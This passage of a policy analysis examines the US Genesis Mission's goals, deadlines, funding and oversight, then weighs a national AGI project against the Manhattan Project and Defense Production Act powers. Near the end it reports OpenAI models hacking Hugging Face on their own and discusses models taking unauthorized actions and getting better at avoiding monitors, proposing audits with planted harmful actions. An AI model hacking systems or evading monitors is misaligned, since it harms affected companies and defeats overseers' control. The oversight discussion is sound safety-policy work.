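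Building AGI is not a stated aim, and the term does not appear in the order. Trump wrote that the country was in a race for "global technology dominance" in AI, and that he wanted AI developed faster and used more widely. But the models to be built under the order specialize in particular sciences, and the department gets other advanced models from companies.

By October 2026 the department was writing "Super Intelligence," or SI, where it had earlier written AI. Trump had adopted the same term for his AI policies in September. The department's purpose does not seem to have changed with the name, since it applies the term to projects on extracting rare-earth metals and designing rugged microchips.

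### What it would mean to double research productivity

The program's best-known goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, which means growth of about 7% a year. That goal comes from the department's own statements and is not in the order either.

The department would first have to decide how to measure productivity. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million a year, tests 200 alloys, publishes 20 papers and gets one alloy into commercial use. With AI and the same budget, it tests 2,000 alloys and publishes 40 papers, but still gets only one alloy into use because safety certification takes as long as before. Its productivity has risen tenfold if measured by alloys tested, doubled if measured by papers, and stayed the same if measured by alloys in commercial use.

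Papers are an especially weak measure now that AI can help write them. Economists often compare economic growth with the number of researchers, and by that standard American research productivity has been falling for decades. Even if productivity recovered, nobody could easily separate the effect of Genesis from that of commercial AI, which scientists would use anyway.

Gil has also spoken of research moving a hundred times faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). The two figures can be compatible. If AI makes half of the work on a project 100 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the project takes 50.5% as long, which is just under twice as fast. Further gains then depend on speeding up the unchanged half, which may be construction, safety testing or waiting for a permit.

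Gil's more specific targets are easier to check. Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists quantum computers that are not error-prone by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 scientists and engineers trained within a decade. But fusion companies were already promising plants by the 2030s, so meeting that date would not show what Genesis had added.

### Deadlines and first results

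The order set deadlines by number of days, from which the dates below are calculated.

| Task | Due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Send at least 20 challenges to the White House science adviser | 23 January 2026 | The department published 26 on 12 February; submission date unconfirmed |
| Identify available federal computing resources | 22 February | Unconfirmed |
| Expand the list with other agencies | Within 30 days of receiving it | Other agencies have added challenges; date unconfirmed |
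| Choose initial data and models, and plan how to add more data | 24 March | Unconfirmed |
| Review robotic laboratories | 22 July | Unconfirmed |
| Seek to demonstrate the platform on one challenge | 21 August | Platform unveiled; timing of a demonstration unconfirmed |
| Report to the president | 24 November | Unconfirmed |

Officials could complete most of these tasks without publishing anything, so an "unconfirmed" task may still have been finished on time. The challenge list may also have reached the White House on time. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) gives only the list's publication date, which was 20 days after the submission deadline.

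The August deadline mattered most, and the department probably came close to meeting it. In July it told winning research teams that they would get access to the platform, including supercomputers, software for running AI agents, and models from companies. The order only required officials to "seek to demonstrate" a first version if they had the money, so the requirement would have been hard to fail outright.

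The department chose its first 278 projects on 22 July. Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that more than 5,000 teams had applied, so roughly one in eighteen succeeded. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87 and companies 19, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. At the time of selection, the department had agreed only to negotiate with the winners and could still drop any of them.

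In October the Department of Energy added 12 larger awards totaling $159 million, and counted 297 projects for the year. In one project, Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed computer simulation of its demonstration tokamak. In another, the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, so that models trained on it can help design hardier crops. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) quotes Gil as saying that these teams had already shown what is possible, but the project descriptions are about future work. On the same day the department launched a graduate fellowship, which the order had also called for.

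By December 2026, Genesis had produced a platform, a list of problems, many partners and several hundred research projects. That was quick for a federal department, but it doesn't yet show that science is moving faster. Few projects could have produced a major discovery within months of being chosen. Gil said in November that preparing old datasets for AI still required a huge effort.

### How much of the money is new

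Genesis had no defined budget at its launch. The largest figure given since then, more than $5 billion, is the total of commitments from about 15 federal agencies. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the House science committee in July that the money would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies. According to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026), he also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Most of the $5 billion is therefore better understood as a shift in what agencies fund than as additional research spending.

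| Source | Amount | What kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | More than $5 billion | Commitments from agency budgets |
| Companies | $2.5 billion | Computing, access to AI models and similar help |
| White House request for an AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | Rejected by both chambers of Congress |
| Senate draft bill, fiscal 2027 | Up to about $468 million | Proposed appropriation across three offices |

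The companies' contribution helps scientists who could not otherwise afford the best models, but its dollar value depends partly on the prices the companies set for their own services. Even if all $7.5 billion from the agencies and companies were new money, it would be less than a quarter of what the Manhattan Project cost in today's dollars.

The White House request for fiscal 2027 would also have relied heavily on existing funds. It included $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, but the House Science Committee calculated that the programs under Gil would together receive only $116 million more than the year before. About nine-tenths of the new office's budget would therefore have had to come from his other programs. Some of that money could have moved with existing AI and quantum work into the new office, and some would have been cut from other science.

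Funding is the most contentious part of the program. Gil has denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). At the July hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, and he said he did not know the details. Critics have reason to be suspicious, because the administration is promoting AI for science while shrinking science budgets.

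The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, published in November, capped funding for Genesis at $467.8 million, or 39% of the amount the White House wanted for the new office (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). According to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Energy Water Bill Summary*, the House bill would increase support for supercomputing, quantum computing and AI, including Genesis, through the existing Office of Science. Neither bill had become law by early December. The department was operating at the previous year's funding levels under a stopgap measure due to expire on 11 December.

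Gil told Wilkinson that the program was "limited by funding" and could not reach its intended scale unless Congress made it "their own." He wants lawmakers from both parties to write Genesis into law, since he expects it to last ten years and a future president could revoke the order in a day. A House Republican introduced the GENESIS Act on 2 December 2025 to give the order the force of law, but AIP's *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act* (2025) lists only two cosponsors, both Republicans. PolicySoup's *GENESIS Act* (2025) lists the bill as still in committee.

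### Who decides, and who checks

Genesis has two leaders. The energy secretary is responsible for the work inside the Department of Energy and has put Gil in charge of it. Kratsios provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies through a White House council. The order lets him convene agencies and help them align their programs, but it doesn't change any agency's legal authority. If NASA and the department disagree about how to spend NASA's money, Gil cannot overrule NASA. Gil's position is closer to that of JIEDDO's directors than to Groves's, although he controls a large part of his own department.

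Outside scientists help officials choose the projects. The department put its July awards through merit review, its form of peer review. But the administration has proposed a rule that would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, decide which research gets federal grants. The rule would affect far more research than Genesis, and thousands of scientists have objected. Kratsios defended the rule by saying that too few proposals aim for groundbreaking ideas. The argument goes back to the 1971 dispute over cancer research.

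The order leaves the energy secretary to write the policies on who owns the results, and on licensing, trade secrets and commercial use, including for inventions from experiments run by AI. Those policies will matter a great deal if a company's model, running on a government supercomputer and trained on public data, finds a valuable drug or material. Trump also asked for partnerships that "maximize public benefit," a phrase that allows very different terms.

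Some of the work will be secret. Genesis brings together data from the civilian laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons. Control Design's *Energy Department announces 26 Genesis Mission science and technology challenges* quotes the agency's head, Brandon Williams, listing "modernizing our nuclear deterrent" among the uses of AI. The program as a whole is public, but the platform must follow the rules on classified information, and outside users must pass security checks and comply with export controls.

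The order creates no independent auditor. The energy secretary must report every year on the state of the platform, scientific advances, partnerships and anything the program still needs. The report goes to the president through Kratsios and the White House budget office, and the order does not require anyone to publish it or send it to Congress. GAO and the department's inspector general can still investigate Genesis, as they can any other department program.

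Congress also controls the budget, but using that power well takes more than approving or refusing a total. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* warns that without stronger protections in the spending bills, the administration could keep delaying research money or moving it elsewhere. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank more sympathetic to Genesis, recommends that the department choose problems with measurable outcomes and build only selected parts of the platform itself. The institute wants Congress to require concrete goals first and then support the program. That order makes sense, because an auditor cannot check whether research productivity has doubled until the department says how it measured the starting point.

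## How far the earlier record carries over to AGI

The Genesis Mission leaves building AGI to private companies. A national AGI project would change that, but it would start in very different conditions from the Manhattan Project in 1942. The companies already have customers and more money than Congress is likely to offer, and nobody has settled what would count as finishing.

Martin and Halina made an early version of this comparison in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, from about 2019. They argued that the bomb project depended on settled science, a narrow technical problem, an unusual concentration of experts, almost unlimited money and fear of Nazi Germany, and that none of these applied to AI. Their point about money no longer holds, and some of their other points also look different in 2026.

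### What would count as AGI

The July 1945 test showed everyone on the Manhattan Project that the bomb worked. Martin and Halina doubted that AGI would have such a clear moment of success, since researchers who study animal minds still disagree about what general intelligence is and how to test for it.

Hastings-Woodhouse uses the usual definition of AGI, which is AI that matches or exceeds people "in all cognitive areas." Another common definition, from OpenAI's charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The table applies both definitions to two hypothetical models that a national project might have built by 2029.

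| Result | All cognitive areas | Most economically valuable work |
|---|---|---|
| Model A outperforms people in jobs that pay 70% of all wages, but is worse than a typical adult at interpreting unfamiliar images | Fails | Succeeds |
| Model B matches a typical adult in every area, but is worse than trained workers at most jobs | Succeeds | Fails |

If a project built Model A, its director could announce success while an auditor told Congress that the program had missed its goal. Model B is possible because a typical adult cannot do most skilled jobs either.

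Judging whether a program had achieved AGI would therefore be more like judging "energy independence" than checking whether a bomb had been built. As a direction for research, though, AGI is closer to the bomb, because most work that improves a model under one definition also helps under the other, whereas the various meanings of energy independence called for different programs. The vagueness would do less harm in the first years than at the end, when officials had to decide whether to pay a bonus, stop the program or believe that a rival had reached AGI first.

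Congress could avoid much of this by naming a task instead, such as building a system that can run the project's own AI research for a month without human help, with outside examiners judging the result. Success would be almost as easy to check as a moon landing. But the project would then aim first at one of the more dangerous abilities, because a system that can improve AI without people is also harder for people to supervise.

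### How much is left to discover

The case that AGI is now mostly a matter of engineering and computing power is much stronger than it was in 2019. Martin and Halina quoted a former DARPA official who thought it would probably take a Manhattan Project to build an AI system as competent as a three-year-old. By 2025, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring PhD experts on advanced science questions. It also scored 25% on FrontierMath, a very difficult math test on which a model released months earlier had scored 2%.

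A government could buy more computing power. The research group Epoch AI considered a program that spent $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of the economy as NASA's budget at its peak. Epoch AI estimated that, at the price of Nvidia's H100 chips, the program could pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations. That is thousands of times more than OpenAI used for GPT-4, and the run could happen about two years earlier than otherwise expected.

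More computing power does not guarantee a particular ability by a particular date. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that researchers do not fully understand how the computing power used in training relates to performance, and that new abilities can surprise even a model's developers. A crash program could pay for many more experiments, but its managers could not schedule discoveries the way Groves scheduled factory construction.

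Results in 2026 were also uneven. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that OpenAI's models hacked the AI startup Hugging Face on their own, without anyone intending it. Hacking a company takes considerable skill, but models that do it without being meant to are not reliable enough to be left alone with important work.

Nobody can set a date for AGI with much confidence. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025 that many people in the industry expected it before the end of the decade, but they had no equivalent of the physics that let Vannevar Bush predict in 1942 roughly when the first bombs would be ready.

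In capability, AGI looks readier than fusion did in 1980, since developers already have working products that improve every few months. Methods for controlling it are much less developed. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's admission that building safe advanced AI could be anywhere "from very easy to impossible." If Congress wanted AGI that people could reliably control, the project would still have to do some basic research, which a deadline might only encourage it to skip.

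### Who pays, and how much

Synthetic fuel companies needed the government because they could not count on customers, but AI companies have more than a billion users. The government would therefore not have to create a market for AI. As one large buyer among many, though, it would have less influence over the product than the Army had over the bomb.

Some AGI work still lacks a commercial buyer. Few customers will pay extra for a model that a foreign intelligence service cannot steal, or for ways to check whether another country is obeying a treaty. Public money would probably make more difference there than in training another general-purpose model.

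The Congressional Research Service put the Manhattan Project's spending at 0.4% of GDP in its peak year. The same share today would be about $133 billion a year. This assumes a GDP of about $33.3 trillion, which is implied by the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The statement recommends $1,072.7 billion and gives this as 3.22% of GDP. Epoch AI's older estimate, made when the economy was smaller, was $122 billion.

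Private spending on AI is already far larger. Epoch AI estimates AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, roughly seven times the $133 billion. Martin and Halina estimate that the bomb cost about $30 billion in total in 2019 dollars, an amount the AI industry now spends in less than two weeks.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the companies' lead. The total is spread over many companies, and much of their equipment serves customers instead of training new models. A government could also concentrate its $133 billion on one goal. But Congress would struggle to provide even that sum, because it equals about an eighth of the defense bill.

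Private money could also run short. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle were on course to spend more on capital investment than their operations brought in as cash by the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow to cover the shortfall for a while. If lenders lost confidence, the companies would have a strong reason to ask for federal loan guarantees. The government would then take on the risk that private investors no longer wanted, as it did with the Great Plains gas plant.

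### What a government could add

If money is not scarce, a national project needs another justification. Supporters usually mention chips, electricity, security and the chance to combine rival teams.

A priority rating could move a project's chip orders ahead of other American orders, but it would not directly increase the supply of chips or bind the factories in Taiwan that make most of the advanced ones. Federal authority may be more useful for securing electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) considers a future system that would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial site uses. The federal government can help finance power plants and transmission lines, and it can speed up permits on federal land.

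If the government built its own computers, it would start behind the leading companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones. Over five years, those rates would multiply company performance by 143 and public performance by 25.

Combining the companies' computers would be faster. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to the frontier laboratories, so in principle a project could gather a great deal of it. If the government combined the computing power of four equally equipped companies, the project would have four times as much as any one of them. But the record for the largest single AI data center has been doubling every seven months. A fourfold gain equals 14 months of growth at that pace, and the government would get it only once. Combining the computers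 would also take them away from paying customers or force those customers to wait.

Bringing the researchers together might be harder still. Martin and Halina point out that refugees from Europe had joined a young generation of American physicists just before the war, and that the war then drew most of the relevant experts into one effort under military secrecy. AI researchers can move to another company or country, so a project that treated them as Groves treated his scientists could lose some of them.

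Security is the strongest of these arguments. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models. But the government can give that help without owning the companies.

### What the law already allows

A president could do a good deal without a new law. Agencies can buy models and computing time under ordinary contracts, as the Pentagon already does. The main emergency power is the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains the three parts still in use:

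- *Title I* lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and fill them before other orders. DX ratings rest on this power.
- *Title III* lets the president expand production with loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies.
- *Title VII* allows voluntary agreements among companies, which can protect them from antitrust claims, and a reserve of executives whom the government can call into service.

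In 2026 Trump used Title III to declare transformers, transmission lines and other grid equipment essential to national defense. The same power could support a data center's electricity supply, although purchases and subsidies above $50 million normally need an act of Congress. The president can waive some of the Defense Production Act's conditions in an emergency.

The Defense Production Act no longer lets the government seize a company's property. Congress let that power lapse in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War.

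The hardest legal questions concern powers that fall between buying a product and taking over the company. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal to claim most computing power for one project depends on Title I. The president would have to find that the chips were "scarce and critical," and that the military could not get enough of them without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Advanced chips might meet that test, but a court could still doubt that Congress meant to let a president end private AI training by buying up the supply.

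It is also unclear whether an official could order a model that a company does not sell, such as one without its usual safeguards. A priority rating clearly affects which order a company fills first, but it is much harder to argue that it also lets the government redesign the product. The question became more pressing in February 2026, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) connected the dispute to the act and noted chief executive Dario Amodei's ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI.

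| Step | Under existing law | What Congress would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Buy models and computing time | Allowed | Provide the money |
| Put federal orders first | Allowed under Title I | Keep renewing the act |
| Let rival companies cooperate | Allowed by voluntary agreement | Nothing, unless it wants to compel them |
| Reserve most chips for one project | Disputed | Grant clear authority |
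| Take over a company or its models | Not allowed under the act | Pass a new law and pay compensation |
| Require approval before training or release | Current federal review is voluntary | Create a licensing system |
| Let a safety board block the project | No such board exists | Give the board binding power |

Even the existing powers under the Defense Production Act are temporary. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, moved the act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported in September that the stopgap had become law. If the act lapses, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, though according to the law firm Haynes Boone they can arguably still place priority orders under old ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing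 the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that the power to approve voluntary agreements does not expire, so voluntary cooperation among companies would have a firmer legal basis than compulsion.

Congress may also narrow the act. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A president could still use Title I for an AGI project by declaring an emergency over AI, but wanting to win a race would no longer be sufficient grounds by itself.

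### Who could check a secret program

A national AGI project would have better reasons for secrecy than a cancer program, because a rival could copy a stolen model at once. The project could still be audited, since GAO, an inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees can work with classified material. They would need technical staff who could understand it, and an auditor inside the project would also need a budget that the project's director could not cut.

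The government's current dealings with AI companies are already hard to follow. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures*, Tucker (2026) reported that lawmakers had criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc." In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) noted in October that the administration had not published its framework for reviewing models. It was therefore unclear which models the framework covered or who could see it. Outsiders who have not read the framework cannot easily tell whether officials are applying it.

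Secret spending needs checking too. In 2025 Congress provided $1 billion for use under the Defense Production Act and, partly to satisfy budget rules, put no further directions in the law. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) found that the administration had used the money for pipelines, power lines and coal plants that Republicans favored, and had announced some of the projects beside candidates in close races. Reporters could notice this because enough of it was public, but if an AI budget were classified, they might never learn why one district got a data center.

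Safety reporting also needs a sensible trigger. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) describes how the Biden administration used the act in 2024 to make companies share their test results. The order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A model with better algorithms could become dangerous below that threshold.

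Hastings-Woodhouse prefers to measure *effective compute*, which also counts gains from better algorithms. When she wrote in 2025, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it rose fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it rose sixfold. If effective compute rose 64-fold, OpenAI's rule would lead to six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two. She would also let employees dissent anonymously by having someone else argue their case, and the project would have to resolve each complaint instead of just recording it.

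The project would also need to measure safety as carefully as speed, and to track both the rate of serious incidents and their total number, because the total can rise even as the rate falls. Suppose a model does one million tasks a day and takes a serious unauthorized action once in every 100,000 tasks, which makes 10 incidents a day. If a year later the rate has fallen to one in a million but the model does 100 million tasks a day, there are 100 incidents a day.

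A fall in the number of harmful actions detected could be misleading if models were getting better at avoiding detection. Auditors could partly solve this by planting a known number of harmful actions and counting how many the monitors caught. They could also hire hackers to try to steal the model, and record how long staff took to report a dangerous ability to the board. A director should not be able to claim success based on speed if these figures are getting worse.

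### What would close it

The Defense Production Act shows how hard it is to end emergency powers. Congress passed it during the Korean War with an expiry date and has since renewed it at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in late 2025, and Congress revived it both times.

But Congress let some of the act's strongest powers end in 1953, when it renewed only three of the seven titles. The titles it dropped included the powers to set prices and wages and to requisition property. A law creating an AGI project could likewise give each power its own expiry date, so that Congress could renew the security program while letting a monopoly on training lapse.

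The law would also need rules for what happens after success, failure or a treaty that limits AI. Closing an atomic plant stops production, but a finished model costs very little to store, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. Somebody would have to decide who kept the copies, who could use them, and whether the companies got their staff and technology back. This would be easier to decide before any official depends on the model.

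### Would AGI be an exception?

The best case that AGI will break the usual pattern begins with the threat from China, which is easier to measure than Germany's was. Vannevar Bush had almost no real information about the German bomb effort, but American officials can download and test the best open Chinese models, which are only months behind the leading American ones. The threat could become more alarming if that gap closed.

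The AI industry is also concentrated. A president could bring together the heads of the leading companies, whereas an energy secretary could not direct millions of drivers and homeowners. Epoch AI expects that the top laboratories may control a much larger share of the world's AI computing power within a few years, which would leave even fewer companies to persuade. AI also has clear military uses, so the state would want it even if commercial demand weakened. Past efforts on cancer, energy and climate never had all three of these conditions.

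The usual pattern may still hold, because each condition can also lead to something short of a national project. The Pentagon can buy military AI from companies that compete for its contracts. A president can ask a few companies to cooperate without merging them. Fear of China may lead to more subsidies and faster permits before it leads to a takeover, since companies welcome that kind of help and would fight a takeover.

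Congress's actions in 2026 fit this better. After the Hugging Face hack, members of both parties introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm," according to Law360. They responded to a frightening incident by seeking power to stop AI rather than build it. Williams (2026) reported in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* that a Senate panel also wanted limits and an oversight board for the Pentagon's investments in companies.

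The government therefore looks more likely to rely on partial authority and contracts with existing companies than to run a single national project. This depends on the companies being able to fund their own growth and willing to sell to the government on terms it accepts. The Anthropic dispute has already tested that willingness. Funding their growth will become harder if capital spending keeps rising faster than cash from operations.
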